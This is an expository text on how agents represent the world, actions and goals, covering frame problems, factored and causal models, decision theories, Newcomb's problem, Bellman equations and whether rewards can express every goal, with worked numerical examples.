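STRIPS needs no frame axioms, but its rule that unlisted facts stay unchanged is safe only if the operators also cover indirect effects. If the model also stores the fact "the key is in the house", leaving with the key makes it false. But the operator for leaving lists no effect on the key, so the program would keep the fact. Nilsson and Fikes handled such cases by separating primitive facts from derived ones. The program stores each derived fact with the primitive facts that support it, and stops relying on it once any of these is removed.

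Logicians wanted a general rule that actions change nothing unless there is evidence that they do. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because the rule's exceptions are open-ended and adding a premise in classical logic never removes a conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, newer logics have more or less solved this technical problem. Philosophers still dispute the wider problem of how an agent could work out which of its many beliefs an action bears on.

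Operators of this kind belong to classical planning, which assumes that actions have deterministic results, that nothing changes unless the agent acts, that the agent knows the initial state and that a plan either reaches the goal or fails. The tiger problem violates most of these assumptions. Listening, for example, doesn't change the doors or the tiger, so its operator would be empty.

### Probabilities for each variable

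Suppose the lock is stiff, and turning the key opens it only 90% of the time. A dynamic Bayesian network can represent this. It is a diagram with the variables at the present step on one side and the same variables at the next step on the other. Arrows show which present values each next value depends on, and each next-step variable has a table of probabilities. The tables for "unlock" are as follows.

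| Variable at the next step | Parents | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Locked, HasKey | 0.1 if locked and the person has the key; 1 if locked and the person doesn't; 0 if already unlocked |
| HasKey | HasKey | 1 if true before, otherwise 0 |
| Inside | Inside | 1 if true before, otherwise 0 |

These tables hold 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 numbers, compared with 64 for a full table over eight states. One such network for each action and a reward function over the variables together form a factored Markov decision process.

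The last two rows only record that nothing changes. As Boutilier and colleagues point out, this is the frame problem again, because each action's network needs a table even for variables the action doesn't affect. Probabilistic STRIPS operators avoid these tables by listing an action's possible outcomes with their probabilities. Any variable not included in an outcome keeps its value. But the list can become very long. If someone sprays ten parts with paint and each has an independent 0.9 chance of being covered, a network needs ten numbers, while a list of outcomes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries.

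Outcome lists are better when effects go together. Suppose that when the lock fails to open, the key has snapped. There are two outcomes: the door is unlocked and the person still has the key (0.9), or the door is locked and the key is gone (0.1). A network that treats the two changes as independent gets each variable right on its own, with a 0.9 chance that the door is unlocked and a 0.9 chance that the person has the key. It also gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to an unlocked door with a broken key, which cannot happen, and another 0.09 to a locked door with an intact one. The remedy is an arrow from one next-step variable to another:

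P(Locked′, HasKey′ | s) = P(Locked′ | s) × P(HasKey′ | Locked′, s)

If every variable needs arrows from nearly all the others, the tables grow to the order of 2^(2n) entries, and factoring saves nothing.

A short description does not reduce the number of states, and planning may still be hard. Aiello and Georgievski note that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-hard even in classical planning, as is solving a POMDP with a finite number of steps.

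### Objects and relations

A dynamic Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so it cannot express a rule about doors in general. In a hotel with 100 doors and 100 keys, it would need separate variables for every lock and every key, and separate tables for each way of using them. A relational description can state the rule once, for any person p, key k and door d:

Unlock(p, k, d): if Has(p, k), Opens(k, d) and Locked(d), then Locked(d) becomes false.

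The rule covers all 10,000 pairs of a key and a door, and it will also cover any door the hotel installs next year. The original STRIPS used descriptions of this kind, and later researchers simplified them to true-or-false facts. *Representation*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a relation "passed" between 1,000 students and 100 courses. This relation stands for 100,000 yes-or-no variables and therefore 2^100,000 states. When the number of objects is unlimited, no list of variables can be complete, so the agent has to reason with relations.

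The numbers become large again when a planner writes out every instance of a rule. Aiello and Georgievski describe a problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, which give 45 million instances of a single "load" action. The relations above also leave out probabilities, which a designer would have to add.

A relational description assumes that someone has already divided the world into objects. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina (2026), in *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures*, define a world by its entities, relations, states, actions, transitions and constraints, and recommend that all the agents in a system share one explicit description of it. They are promoting a platform built on this idea, but concede that the approach suits companies and games much better than robots in unknown spaces, which have to infer from perception what objects there are.

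### One set of states, several sets of variables

Each pixel in a robot's camera image is a variable, so a black-and-white image of 30 by 30 pixels has 900 variables and 2⁹⁰⁰ possible states. Handwriting recognition systems describe such images by features like line segments, each of which is a function of many pixels. The set of possible images is the same under either description, so the states alone do not determine the variables.

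A two-bit example shows what depends on the choice of variables. Let x be the bit that enters a noisy telephone line and y the bit that comes out. Their exclusive or, x XOR y, is 1 if they differ, so it records whether the line flipped the bit. Suppose x is 1 with probability 0.3, and the line flips the bit with probability 0.1 whatever the input.

| x | y | x XOR y | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
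| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |

Either pair, (x, y) or (x, x XOR y), identifies each of the four states. The input x and the output y are strongly dependent, since y is 1 with probability 0.9 when x is 1 and 0.1 when x is 0, but x and x XOR y are independent. The second description therefore needs only two numbers, 0.3 and 0.1, to specify the whole distribution, while the first needs three.

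The choice of variables also affects what counts as leaving things unchanged. An action that reverses x and leaves y alone changes one variable in the first description and both in the second. An action that reverses both x and y changes both variables in the first description but only one in the second, because x XOR y stays the same. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this point with a joke, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which every particle in the universe is a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching the refrigerator off then changes a property of every particle, so the rule that most actions leave most things unchanged no longer looks true. The rule depends on a suitable choice of properties, which logic doesn't supply.

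### Inferring the variables

Most methods for learning a model from data take the variables as given. Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, starts with only a finite set of possible observations and their probabilities, and infers the variables from them. A variable is a partition, a way of sorting the elements of a set into groups. A factorisation is a collection of partitions, each with at least two groups, such that any choice of one group from every partition has exactly one element in common.

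A set of four elements has four factorisations. One uses a single variable with four values. The other three use the pairs of bits {x, y}, {x, x XOR y} and {y, x XOR y}. All three bits together do not form a factorisation, because some combinations of values, such as x = 0, y = 0 and x XOR y = 1, match no element. The number of factorisations rises steeply for larger sets, except that a set with a prime number of elements has only one. A set of sixteen elements, enough for four yes-or-no variables, has about 182 billion.

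Given a factorisation, the history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. (This is different from an agent's history, its sequence of observations and actions.) If the factors are x and x XOR y, the history of x is {x} and the history of y contains both factors. Garrabrant calls two variables orthogonal if their histories have no factor in common, and says that one variable comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. By his main theorem, two variables are orthogonal exactly when they are independent in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, which requires a more complicated definition of history.

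The telephone line shows how an inference works. Let v = x XOR y, and suppose we know only that x and v are independent and that v is not constant. Some of the true factors may be unobserved.

1. Anyone who knows y and v can compute x, so every factor in the history of x is in the history of y or of v.
2. Since x and v are independent, their histories share no factor, so the whole history of x lies within the history of y.
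3. By the same argument with x and v exchanged, the whole history of v lies within the history of y.
4. Since v is not constant, its history contains at least one factor. That factor belongs to the history of y but not to that of x, so x comes before y.

This is the right answer for a telephone line, and it follows without any experiment on the line. "Before" here means only that one history contains another, and reading it as order in time is an interpretation. Garrabrant also suggests reading it as a sign of which concepts are more basic. On that reading, the input and the line's error are basic, and the output is derived from them.

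Causal graphs, the standard tool for such inferences, can fail when some variables are functions of others. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), which recasts the same theory, gives an example with a set of readings, their average, and a third quantity equal to the average plus random noise. Once we know either the readings or the average, learning the other doesn't help us predict the third quantity. Yet the third quantity depends on the two taken together, and no causal graph has exactly this pattern of independences. A factored space can represent it, because the average is just another function of the factors.

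The theorem covers only finite sets, and it is unknown whether any algorithm can always determine if a given order in time follows from a given list of independences. The probabilities alone also do not determine the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues remark that every distribution has a trivial model with a single factor and may have many others. To rule out the trivial model of the telephone line, we must assume that the independence of x and v reflects the structure of the world and is not a numerical coincidence.

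That assumption can fail in very simple cases. Suppose the input x is 1 with probability 0.5 instead of 0.3. Then v is independent of x and also of y. If both independences were structural, the history of v would share no factor with that of x or that of y. But v is a function of x and y, so its history would have to be empty and v would be constant, which it is not. No finite factored set can therefore make both independences structural. We would have to treat one as a coincidence, and we can't use the probabilities to choose which, because exchanging x and y now leaves them unchanged. Keeping the independence of v and x puts the input before the output, while keeping the other reverses that order.

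## How a model represents actions and the agent itself

If the input to the telephone line is equally likely to be 0 or 1, we cannot tell from the probabilities whether the input or the output comes first, but we can find out by acting on the line. If we set the input to 1, the output will be 1 nine times in ten, but if we force the output to 1, the input will still be 1 only half of the time. A model needs a representation of actions to predict the results of such experiments, and the formalisms define actions differently.

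### Functions and labels

Savage defines an act as a function from states to consequences. Every act takes the same states as its input, so anyone who uses this definition must assume that the true state does not depend on which act is chosen.

Planning and reinforcement learning treat an action as a label on a change of state. *Algebras of actions in an agent's representations of the world* (Dean, Alonso and Mondragón, 2023) represents the world as a diagram with an arrow for each possible transition, and labels an arrow with an action if the agent can bring about that transition. Two different arrows out of the same state must have different labels, so a state and an action determine at most one next state. One action, doing nothing, leaves every state as it is. If a state has no arrow for an action, the action is undefined there.

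Dean and colleagues' running example is an agent on a two-by-two grid that wraps round at the edges. Up and down have the same effect in every state, and so do left and right. Suppose two sequences of moves count as the same action whenever they lead to the same place from every starting point. The infinitely many sequences then reduce to four actions: stay, up, right, and up followed by right. Doing any of these twice returns the agent to where it started. Earlier work on such representations assumed that the agent can always undo its actions. Dean and colleagues drop this assumption because many worlds contain irreversible actions, such as breaking an egg.

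The definition allows an action labelled "up" to move the agent up from one square and left from another, so the label alone does not help to predict what the action will do in a state where nobody has tried it. In a Markov decision process, the same action in the same state can even lead to different next states.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose there is a storm on 20% of days, and a barometer reads low on 90% of stormy days and 10% of calm ones. Someone who sees a low reading should raise the probability of a storm from 0.2 to

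0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18/0.26 ≈ 0.69

*Quantum Causal Models* (2019) describes a case in which someone instead seals the barometer in an airtight box and forces it to show a particular pressure. The barometer's reading does not affect the weather, so the probability of a storm remains 0.2.

The standard formal treatment comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, define a structural model as a set of background variables with a probability distribution, a set of modelled variables, and one function for each modelled variable that computes its value from other variables. The barometer needs two functions:

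weather = f_W(u_W)

reading = f_B(weather, u_B)

Here u_W and u_B stand for everything else that affects the weather and the needle. The intervention do(reading = low) deletes the second function, puts the constant "low" in its place and leaves the rest of the model alone. If M is the original model and M_x is the model after the intervention do(x), then

P_M(y | do(x)) = P_{M_x}(y)

The definition assumes that each function describes a separate mechanism, which stays the same unless someone intervenes on it. If the person who forces the needle also seeds the clouds, the definition gives the wrong answer.

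A table of probabilities cannot replace the functions. *Reconciling Causality and Statistics* (2020) points out that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal model that generates a distribution and not on the distribution alone. For example, a world in which the needle controls the weather would have the same joint probabilities as the real one, to within rounding, if the needle read low on 26% of days and storms followed 69% of low readings and 2.7% of the others. But forcing the needle low in that world would raise the probability of a storm to 0.69.

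The difference matters to anyone who chooses actions from records. Suppose a storm damages 50% of boats at sea and 20% of boats in port, and calm weather damages none. A skipper who judges the weather by eye sails on 10% of stormy days and 90% of calm days.

| Choice | Frequency of damage in the skipper's log | Probability of damage if someone fixes the choice in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Put out | 0.01/0.74 ≈ 1.4% | 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% |
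| Stay in port | 0.036/0.26 ≈ 13.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% |

A naive reader of the log would conclude that the port is ten times as dangerous as the sea. The weather is a confounder, a common cause of the choice and the damage. If the log also records the weather, the reader can compare stormy days with stormy days and calm with calm, and weight each comparison by how common that weather is:

P(damage | do(put out)) = Σ_w P(damage | put out, w) P(w) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.1

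According to *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, passive observations are enough to determine the effect of manipulating a variable whenever they include that variable's direct causes. If the skipper's log leaves out the weather, which influences both his choice and the damage, a longer log does not help. Choosing by coin toss each morning would remove the problem, because nothing could then influence both.

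An influence diagram adds decision nodes and utility nodes to such a diagram. A decision node stands for a variable that the agent sets, and the arrows into it show what the agent knows when it chooses. A utility node scores the result as a function of its parents. Solving the diagram means finding the policy with the highest expected utility.

If the catch is worth 5 units and damage is worth −100, a skipper with no information about the weather expects 5 − 10 = −5 if he puts out and −4 if he stays, so he should stay. Adding an arrow from the barometer to the decision lets him put out unless the needle is low. He then brings home a catch on 74% of days and suffers damage on 4.6%, for an expected utility of 3.7 − 4.6 = −0.9, so the arrow is worth 3.1 units a day to him.

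### Actions that take time

Putting to sea is one choice in the diagram, but it consists of many smaller ones. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extend Markov decision processes to cover such cases. Their "options" are courses of action with three components:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent can start the option;
- a policy, which selects actions while the option lasts;
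- a termination condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state.

A single action is an option that can start wherever the action is available and always stops after one step. An agent can therefore use the same method to choose between muscle movements as to choose between longer activities, such as picking up an object and travelling to a distant city.

The framework assumes that the agent sees the state, but beliefs can serve as states in the two-door problem. Take the option "listen until one side leads by two growls", started at a belief of 0.5. Two successive growls agree with probability 0.745, and if they disagree the belief returns to 0.5, so the option takes 2/0.745 ≈ 2.7 steps on average. Its expected reward is −2.7, and it ends with a belief of 0.97 in one side. Opening the opposite door is then worth 6.7, so the whole plan is worth about 4. The agent can compare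 that value with −45 for opening a door immediately, without considering each sequence of growls separately.

Older theory treated extended actions as indivisible. Sutton and colleagues keep the policy inside each extended action, or option, open to inspection, so an agent can learn about an option from part of its execution or interrupt it when it finds something better. Two agents in the same state may act differently because they are partway through different options, so a complete prediction of an agent's behavior needs a variable that describes the agent rather than its environment.

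### Beliefs about one's own acts

Richard Jeffrey in 1965 and the mathematician Ethan Bolker in 1967 developed a decision theory that has room for such variables. It has no separate sets of states, acts and consequences. Everything is a proposition, and an act, in the definition by Jeffrey that Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) quote in *Cartesian Frames*, is a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. "There will be a storm" and "I will put out" both have a probability P and a desirability U. If X and Y cannot both be true and at least one of them has positive probability, then

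U(X or Y) = [P(X) U(X) + P(Y) U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

so the desirability of "X or Y" is an average that lies between the other two.

Suppose the skipper has not yet looked at the sky but expects to act on it as he always does. Putting out is worth 5 − 50 = −45 in a storm and 5 in calm weather, and staying is worth −20 and 0. He calculates:

U(I put out) = (0.02 × (−45) + 0.72 × 5) / 0.74 ≈ 3.6

U(I stay) = (0.18 × (−20) + 0.08 × 0) / 0.26 ≈ −13.8

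These numbers measure how welcome each proposition would be as news. "I will put out" is good news because it is a sign of calm weather. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest desirability, here putting out. Causal decision theory scores acts by their effects and recommends staying, since −4 is better than −5. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which defends the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, stresses that the framework accommodates both rules.

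Defenders of the evidential rule can answer that the skipper should look at the sky first. If it looks stormy, he gives a storm a probability of 0.69, and his choice is no further evidence about the weather. Putting out to sea is then worth −29.6 and staying −13.8, so he stays in port under both rules. This reply works whenever an agent can observe whatever links its choice to the outcome.

The essay criticizes Savage's framework for giving the agent no probabilities for its own acts, because acts and states belong to separate sets. It also criticizes the framework for requiring the agent to rank impossible acts, such as one that starts a nuclear war if it rains and brings an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker require preferences only between propositions that the agent considers possible.

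A reader of the essay replies that Savage's framework can include beliefs about one's own acts if the words "state", "action" and "consequence" are stretched. The skipper might write himself an order tonight, and the state might record how he would respond tomorrow to each order. He would then have probabilities for tomorrow's conduct but still none for writing the order. The framework would also still require him to rank impossible acts. Savage's axioms do have the advantage of fixing the probabilities uniquely, while Bolker's leave some freedom in them unless the modeller adds further conditions, such as unbounded utility.

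### Where the agent ends

Jeffrey's framework lets a model include the agent, but it does not specify the boundary between the agent and the environment. Garrabrant and colleagues let the modeller choose that boundary. Their Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of options from A and E. It can be drawn as a table like Savage's, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. A frame does not require probabilities or preferences, and it does not have to include every conceivable row.

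Several frames can describe the same worlds. Suppose an alarm sounds if either the skipper or the mate presses a button. In the skipper's frame, the mate's choice is part of the environment and appears in the columns. In the crew's frame, each row is a pair of choices and the environment has one column. Different frames can also describe one agent at different times. After a driver promises not to use the highway, her frame has fewer rows, and Garrabrant and colleagues count her as a subagent of her earlier self.

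The framework defines observation in terms of the agent's options, so it needs no separate component for it. An agent can observe whether there is a storm if, for any two of its options a and b, it also has the option "a if there is a storm, otherwise b". It can control a fact if one of its options makes the fact true whatever the environment does and another makes it false. No agent can both observe and control the same fact, provided the environment has at least one option. If it could, it would have an option that makes the fact false if it is true and true if it is false, which is a contradiction. Because the framework assumes free choice, it does not show how to find an agent in a description of the world that contains only physical laws.

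A Cartesian world model keeps the boundary fixed and describes what is on the agent's side of it. It is a POMDP without rewards but with internal states for the agent, and each step has four parts:

1. The agent's internal state determines its action.
2. The action and the environment's state determine the probabilities of the environment's next state.
3. That state and the action determine the probabilities of an observation.
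4. The observation and the old internal state determine the probabilities of a new internal state.

For the agent at the two doors, the internal state could be the number of left growls heard minus the number of right growls. The model can also describe a less capable agent that remembers only the last growl. But the environment can affect the internal state only through observations, so the model cannot represent someone opening the robot and swapping its memory card.

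Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, want to remove the boundary between agent and environment altogether. Physical laws give no observer a special role, so an agent that separates itself from its environment needs "bridge rules" in addition to those laws, to locate it in the universe and translate physical states into its observations. They argue that these rules distort its reasoning. "Every pixel of my camera is black" is a simple statement about observations but a complicated one about physics. An agent like AIXI, which prefers simple programs, may therefore take seriously the hypothesis that the laws of nature change when a towel covers its camera.

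Their alternative is a joint belief about the state of the universe and the outputs of computer programs, one of which is the agent's own. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform is then used to determine which programs the universe runs. Suppose a lamp would be red with probability 0.9 if a program's output is 0, and with probability 0.3 if the output is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so the probability that the universe does not run the program is at most 0.4. The agent finds itself by working out which inputs the universe runs the agent's code on.

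The theory covers only finite sets so far. The bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't, so Kosoy and Appel require that running more programs never makes things worse. This implies that for an agent that cares only about its own experience, death is the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself is always welcome. They note that people can imagine worlds worse than nothing, and they leave open whether the formalism is wrong or people are imperfect physicalists.

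### An agent whose action is predicted

In Newcomb's problem, the environment contains a predictor of the agent. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and let p be the probability that the opaque box is full.

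| Model | What the choice leaves unchanged | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table with the contents of the box as columns | The contents | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Intervention on the action | The contents | $1,000,000 × p | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 |
| Jeffrey–Bolker with the evidential rule | The predictor's accuracy | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Table with "predictor right" and "predictor wrong" as columns | The predictor's accuracy | $900,000 | $101,000 |

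The two tables contain the same four worlds and differ only in their columns. Garrabrant and colleagues use the boxes' contents as columns, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in each column. An opponent can instead use columns for whether the prediction was right and recommend taking one box, still within Savage's framework. One objection to these columns is that a state should lie outside the agent's control, but once the money is in place, the agent's choice determines whether the prediction was right.

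This case has the same form as the telephone line. The action is the input, the prediction is the output, and the predictor's error is the flipped bit. Garrabrant's rule for the line therefore places the action before the prediction, unless the two choices are equally likely, in which case the rule gives no answer. Since the predictor acted first, "before" here can only mean that the action is more basic.

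A causal model can also give either answer, depending on which variable the agent is taken to choose. Suppose the agent's program determines its action and also the prediction, since the predictor has studied the program. Intervening on the action doesn't change the prediction, which favours taking both boxes, while intervening on the program changes both the action and the prediction, which favours taking one. Kosoy and Appel have the agent choose the program's output wherever the universe runs the program, which would include a copy inside the predictor. In a Cartesian world model, the environment would have to contain a copy of the agent's decision rule that changes whenever the rule does, and how to add this link is an open problem.

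In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn how similar other agents are to them. Each agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, so it can use its actions as evidence about other agents. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one AI system. Suppose each copy gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the copies make the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 5 − 4q for defecting, so cooperation is better under the evidential rule when q exceeds 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agents' predictions converge to the truth if their initial hypotheses include the true universe, with the agents in it, and they construct such a set of hypotheses for idealised agents.

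An agent that predicts its own actions accurately can become certain that it will cooperate. It then gives defection a probability of zero, which leaves the value of defecting undefined in Jeffrey's formula because the denominator is zero. In the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, one reply accepts this and suggests that many thoughts about what one should have done are lessons for similar choices in the future. Pearl's definition still gives a result for an act that the agent is certain not to choose, because an intervention replaces the function that produces the action.

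## Valuation functions: reward, value and utility

The scores in the examples so far apply to different kinds of things. The −100 for opening the tiger's door is the score for a single step, while the −7.5 for listening once and then opening a door is the score for a whole plan. The $1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem is an amount of money, which may or may not measure how much the agent wants it. Four functions with different inputs cover these cases.

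| Function | Input | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, R(s, a) | A state and an action | How good this one step is |
| Return, G | A history | The total of its rewards, usually discounted |
| Value, V^π(s) | A state, given a policy π | The return to expect from that state onwards |
| Utility, u(x) | An outcome | A score whose expected value ranks gambles over outcomes |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the term "reward" to operant conditioning, the psychological study of how animals learn from the consequences of what they do.

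Later rewards usually count for less. If a history contains the rewards r_0, r_1, r_2 and so on, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, its return is

G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …

The value of a state is the average return over all the histories that could follow it, weighted by their probabilities under the policy.

### A machine that breaks

Suppose a working machine earns a reward of 1 in each step and breaks with probability 0.1 at the end of each step. A broken machine earns nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the machine works for three steps and then breaks, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

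We can find the value of the working state without listing every such history. A working machine earns 1 now. With probability 0.9 it will still be working at the next step, when it will be worth as much as it is today, discounted by 0.9. Therefore

V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V(working)

which gives 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The broken state is worth 0.

Now suppose the owner can repair a broken machine, which costs 2 and takes one step. The two values depend on each other:

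V(working) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 × V(working) + 0.1 × V(broken)]

V(broken) = −2 + 0.9 × V(working)

The solution is 7.52 for the working state and 4.77 for the broken one. The reward for working is still 1, but a working machine is worth 2.26 more than before because a breakdown now matters less. Unlike reward, value depends on the transition function and the available actions.

Both calculations are instances of the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. For an agent that always acts as well as possible, it is

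V\*(s) = max_a [R(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′)]

The expression in square brackets is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, usually written Q(s, a). The maximum selects the best action. If a repair costs more than 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74, leaving the machine broken is best. Leaving it broken is also best if a repair costs 2 and the discount factor is only 0.5.

Solving the equation requires the transition function, but an agent can also estimate Q from experience, without ever learning the probability that the machine will break. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, describes a basic method, Q-learning. After each step, the agent moves its estimate of Q(s, a) part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. If the estimates start at 0 and move halfway each time, two steps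 with a working machine raise the estimate for running it to 0.5 and then to 0.975. In many conditions, the estimates converge on the correct values.

### The value of another growl

In the two-door problem, opening the door that the agent thinks is safe has a positive expected reward once one side leads by two growls. But applying the Bellman equation to beliefs shows that the agent should wait longer before opening a door. The table assumes that the game ends when a door opens and that the agent does not discount future rewards.

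| Belief in the likelier side | Open the other door now | Listen again, then act optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −45 | 5.2 |
| 0.85 | −6.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.97 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.6 |

At a belief of 0.97, listening again has an immediate reward of −1 but a value of 7.8, so the agent should keep listening until one side leads by three growls. A policy that stops at a lead of two has a value of about 4 from the start, compared with 5.2 for the best policy.

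### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

These calculations average a reward of 10 with a penalty of 100, which makes sense only if the numbers measure how the agent would trade one risk against another. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 when such numbers exist. They considered preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Unlike Savage, they took the probabilities as given. Their theorem has four axioms:

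- Completeness: for any lotteries A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

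Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A is at least as good as B exactly when A's expected utility is at least as high as B's. The preferences determine u except for its zero point and unit, so au + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b.

The proof shows how to measure utility. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any other outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. In the two-door problem, a certain loss of 1 is as good as a 0.9 chance of the prize and a 0.1 chance of the tiger, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Its utility is therefore 0.9.

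A ranking of the outcomes would not be enough. The agent-foundations page *Values* gives the example of an agent that can go left, which changes nothing, or right, which leads to either a good outcome or a bad one. Knowing that the good outcome is better than no change, and that no change is better than the bad outcome, does not help the agent choose.

A utility function can be changed in more ways than a reward function without affecting an agent's decisions. Adding 2 to the utility of every complete history changes no decision, but adding 2 to the reward for every step of the two-door problem changes the reward for listening from −1 to 1, so an agent that does not discount would listen forever.

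In either case, a single number has no meaning on its own. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it helps express, and two different reward functions can express the same preferences.

### Whether rewards can express every goal

Some goals may be impossible to express as rewards. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed in 2004 that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this "reward hypothesis" is true depends on what one means by goals and purposes.

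Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study which tasks a designer can convey to an agent through a reward function. They consider only Markov rewards, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. A task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of trajectories. A reward function expresses a set of acceptable policies if every policy in the set is optimal from the starting state and every other policy is worse. Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some that no Markov reward can express.

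Their main example resembles the exclusive or (XOR). There are two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it uses each action in exactly one state. Suppose the states are two rooms, and the agent alternates between them whatever it does. Let x_1 and x_2 be the rewards for the two actions in the first room, and y_1 and y_2 the rewards in the second. The policy that takes action i in the first room and action j in the second has the value

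V_ij = (x_i + γy_j) / (1 − γ²)

It follows that V_12 + V_21 = V_11 + V_22. If the two acceptable policies, 12 and 21, are optimal, then 11 and 22 must be optimal too. The reward in one room cannot depend on what the agent does in the other. "Always move in the same direction" fails on a grid for the same reason, because the agent's position does not show which direction it first chose.

Such tasks are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and under nearly all conditions some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm for finding a suitable reward function whenever one exists. Abel and Ho later overstated the theorem, as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. In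 an environment with one state, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by rewarding those actions equally and the others less.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories. If these satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history h has a utility, and the reward for a further step t can simply be the change in utility:

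r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

This makes the reward hypothesis true but not very useful, because whoever calculates the reward may have to remember the entire history. For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

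where γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1 that may differ from step to step. An experience can make the choice between two futures matter less, but it cannot reverse their order. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The XOR task violates the fifth axiom. If the agent takes action 1 in the first room, action 2 is better in the second room, but if it takes action 2 first, action 1 is better.

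The two papers are therefore consistent. They leave open whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy the fifth axiom. The XOR task suggests that it does not, since it is not irrational to want an agent to alternate between two actions. If the state also recorded the agent's last action, a Markov reward could express the task by giving 1 for each change of action. Whether a goal satisfies the axiom depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state.

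### Histories, several scales and missing comparisons

More memory does not help with every violation. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. To penalize risk, it scores each policy by the expected total minus a multiple of the total's variance. If the multiple is greater than 2, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so the total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to the fifth axiom and recommend adding the first payment to the state.

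But a penalty on variance can also violate independence. If the score is the mean minus 3 times the variance, a certain 1 scores 1 and an even chance of 1 or 2 scores 0.75. If each option is then given only a 50% chance of being used, with a payoff of 10 otherwise, the scores become −55.25 and about −48.8, so the order reverses. No utility function over histories can represent these preferences, however much the state records.

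*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms under which preferences that depend on the whole past but remain consistent over time still have a valuation with a recursive form, like the Bellman equation. One axiom requires the agent's current preferences to agree with those it will have once it knows the next state.

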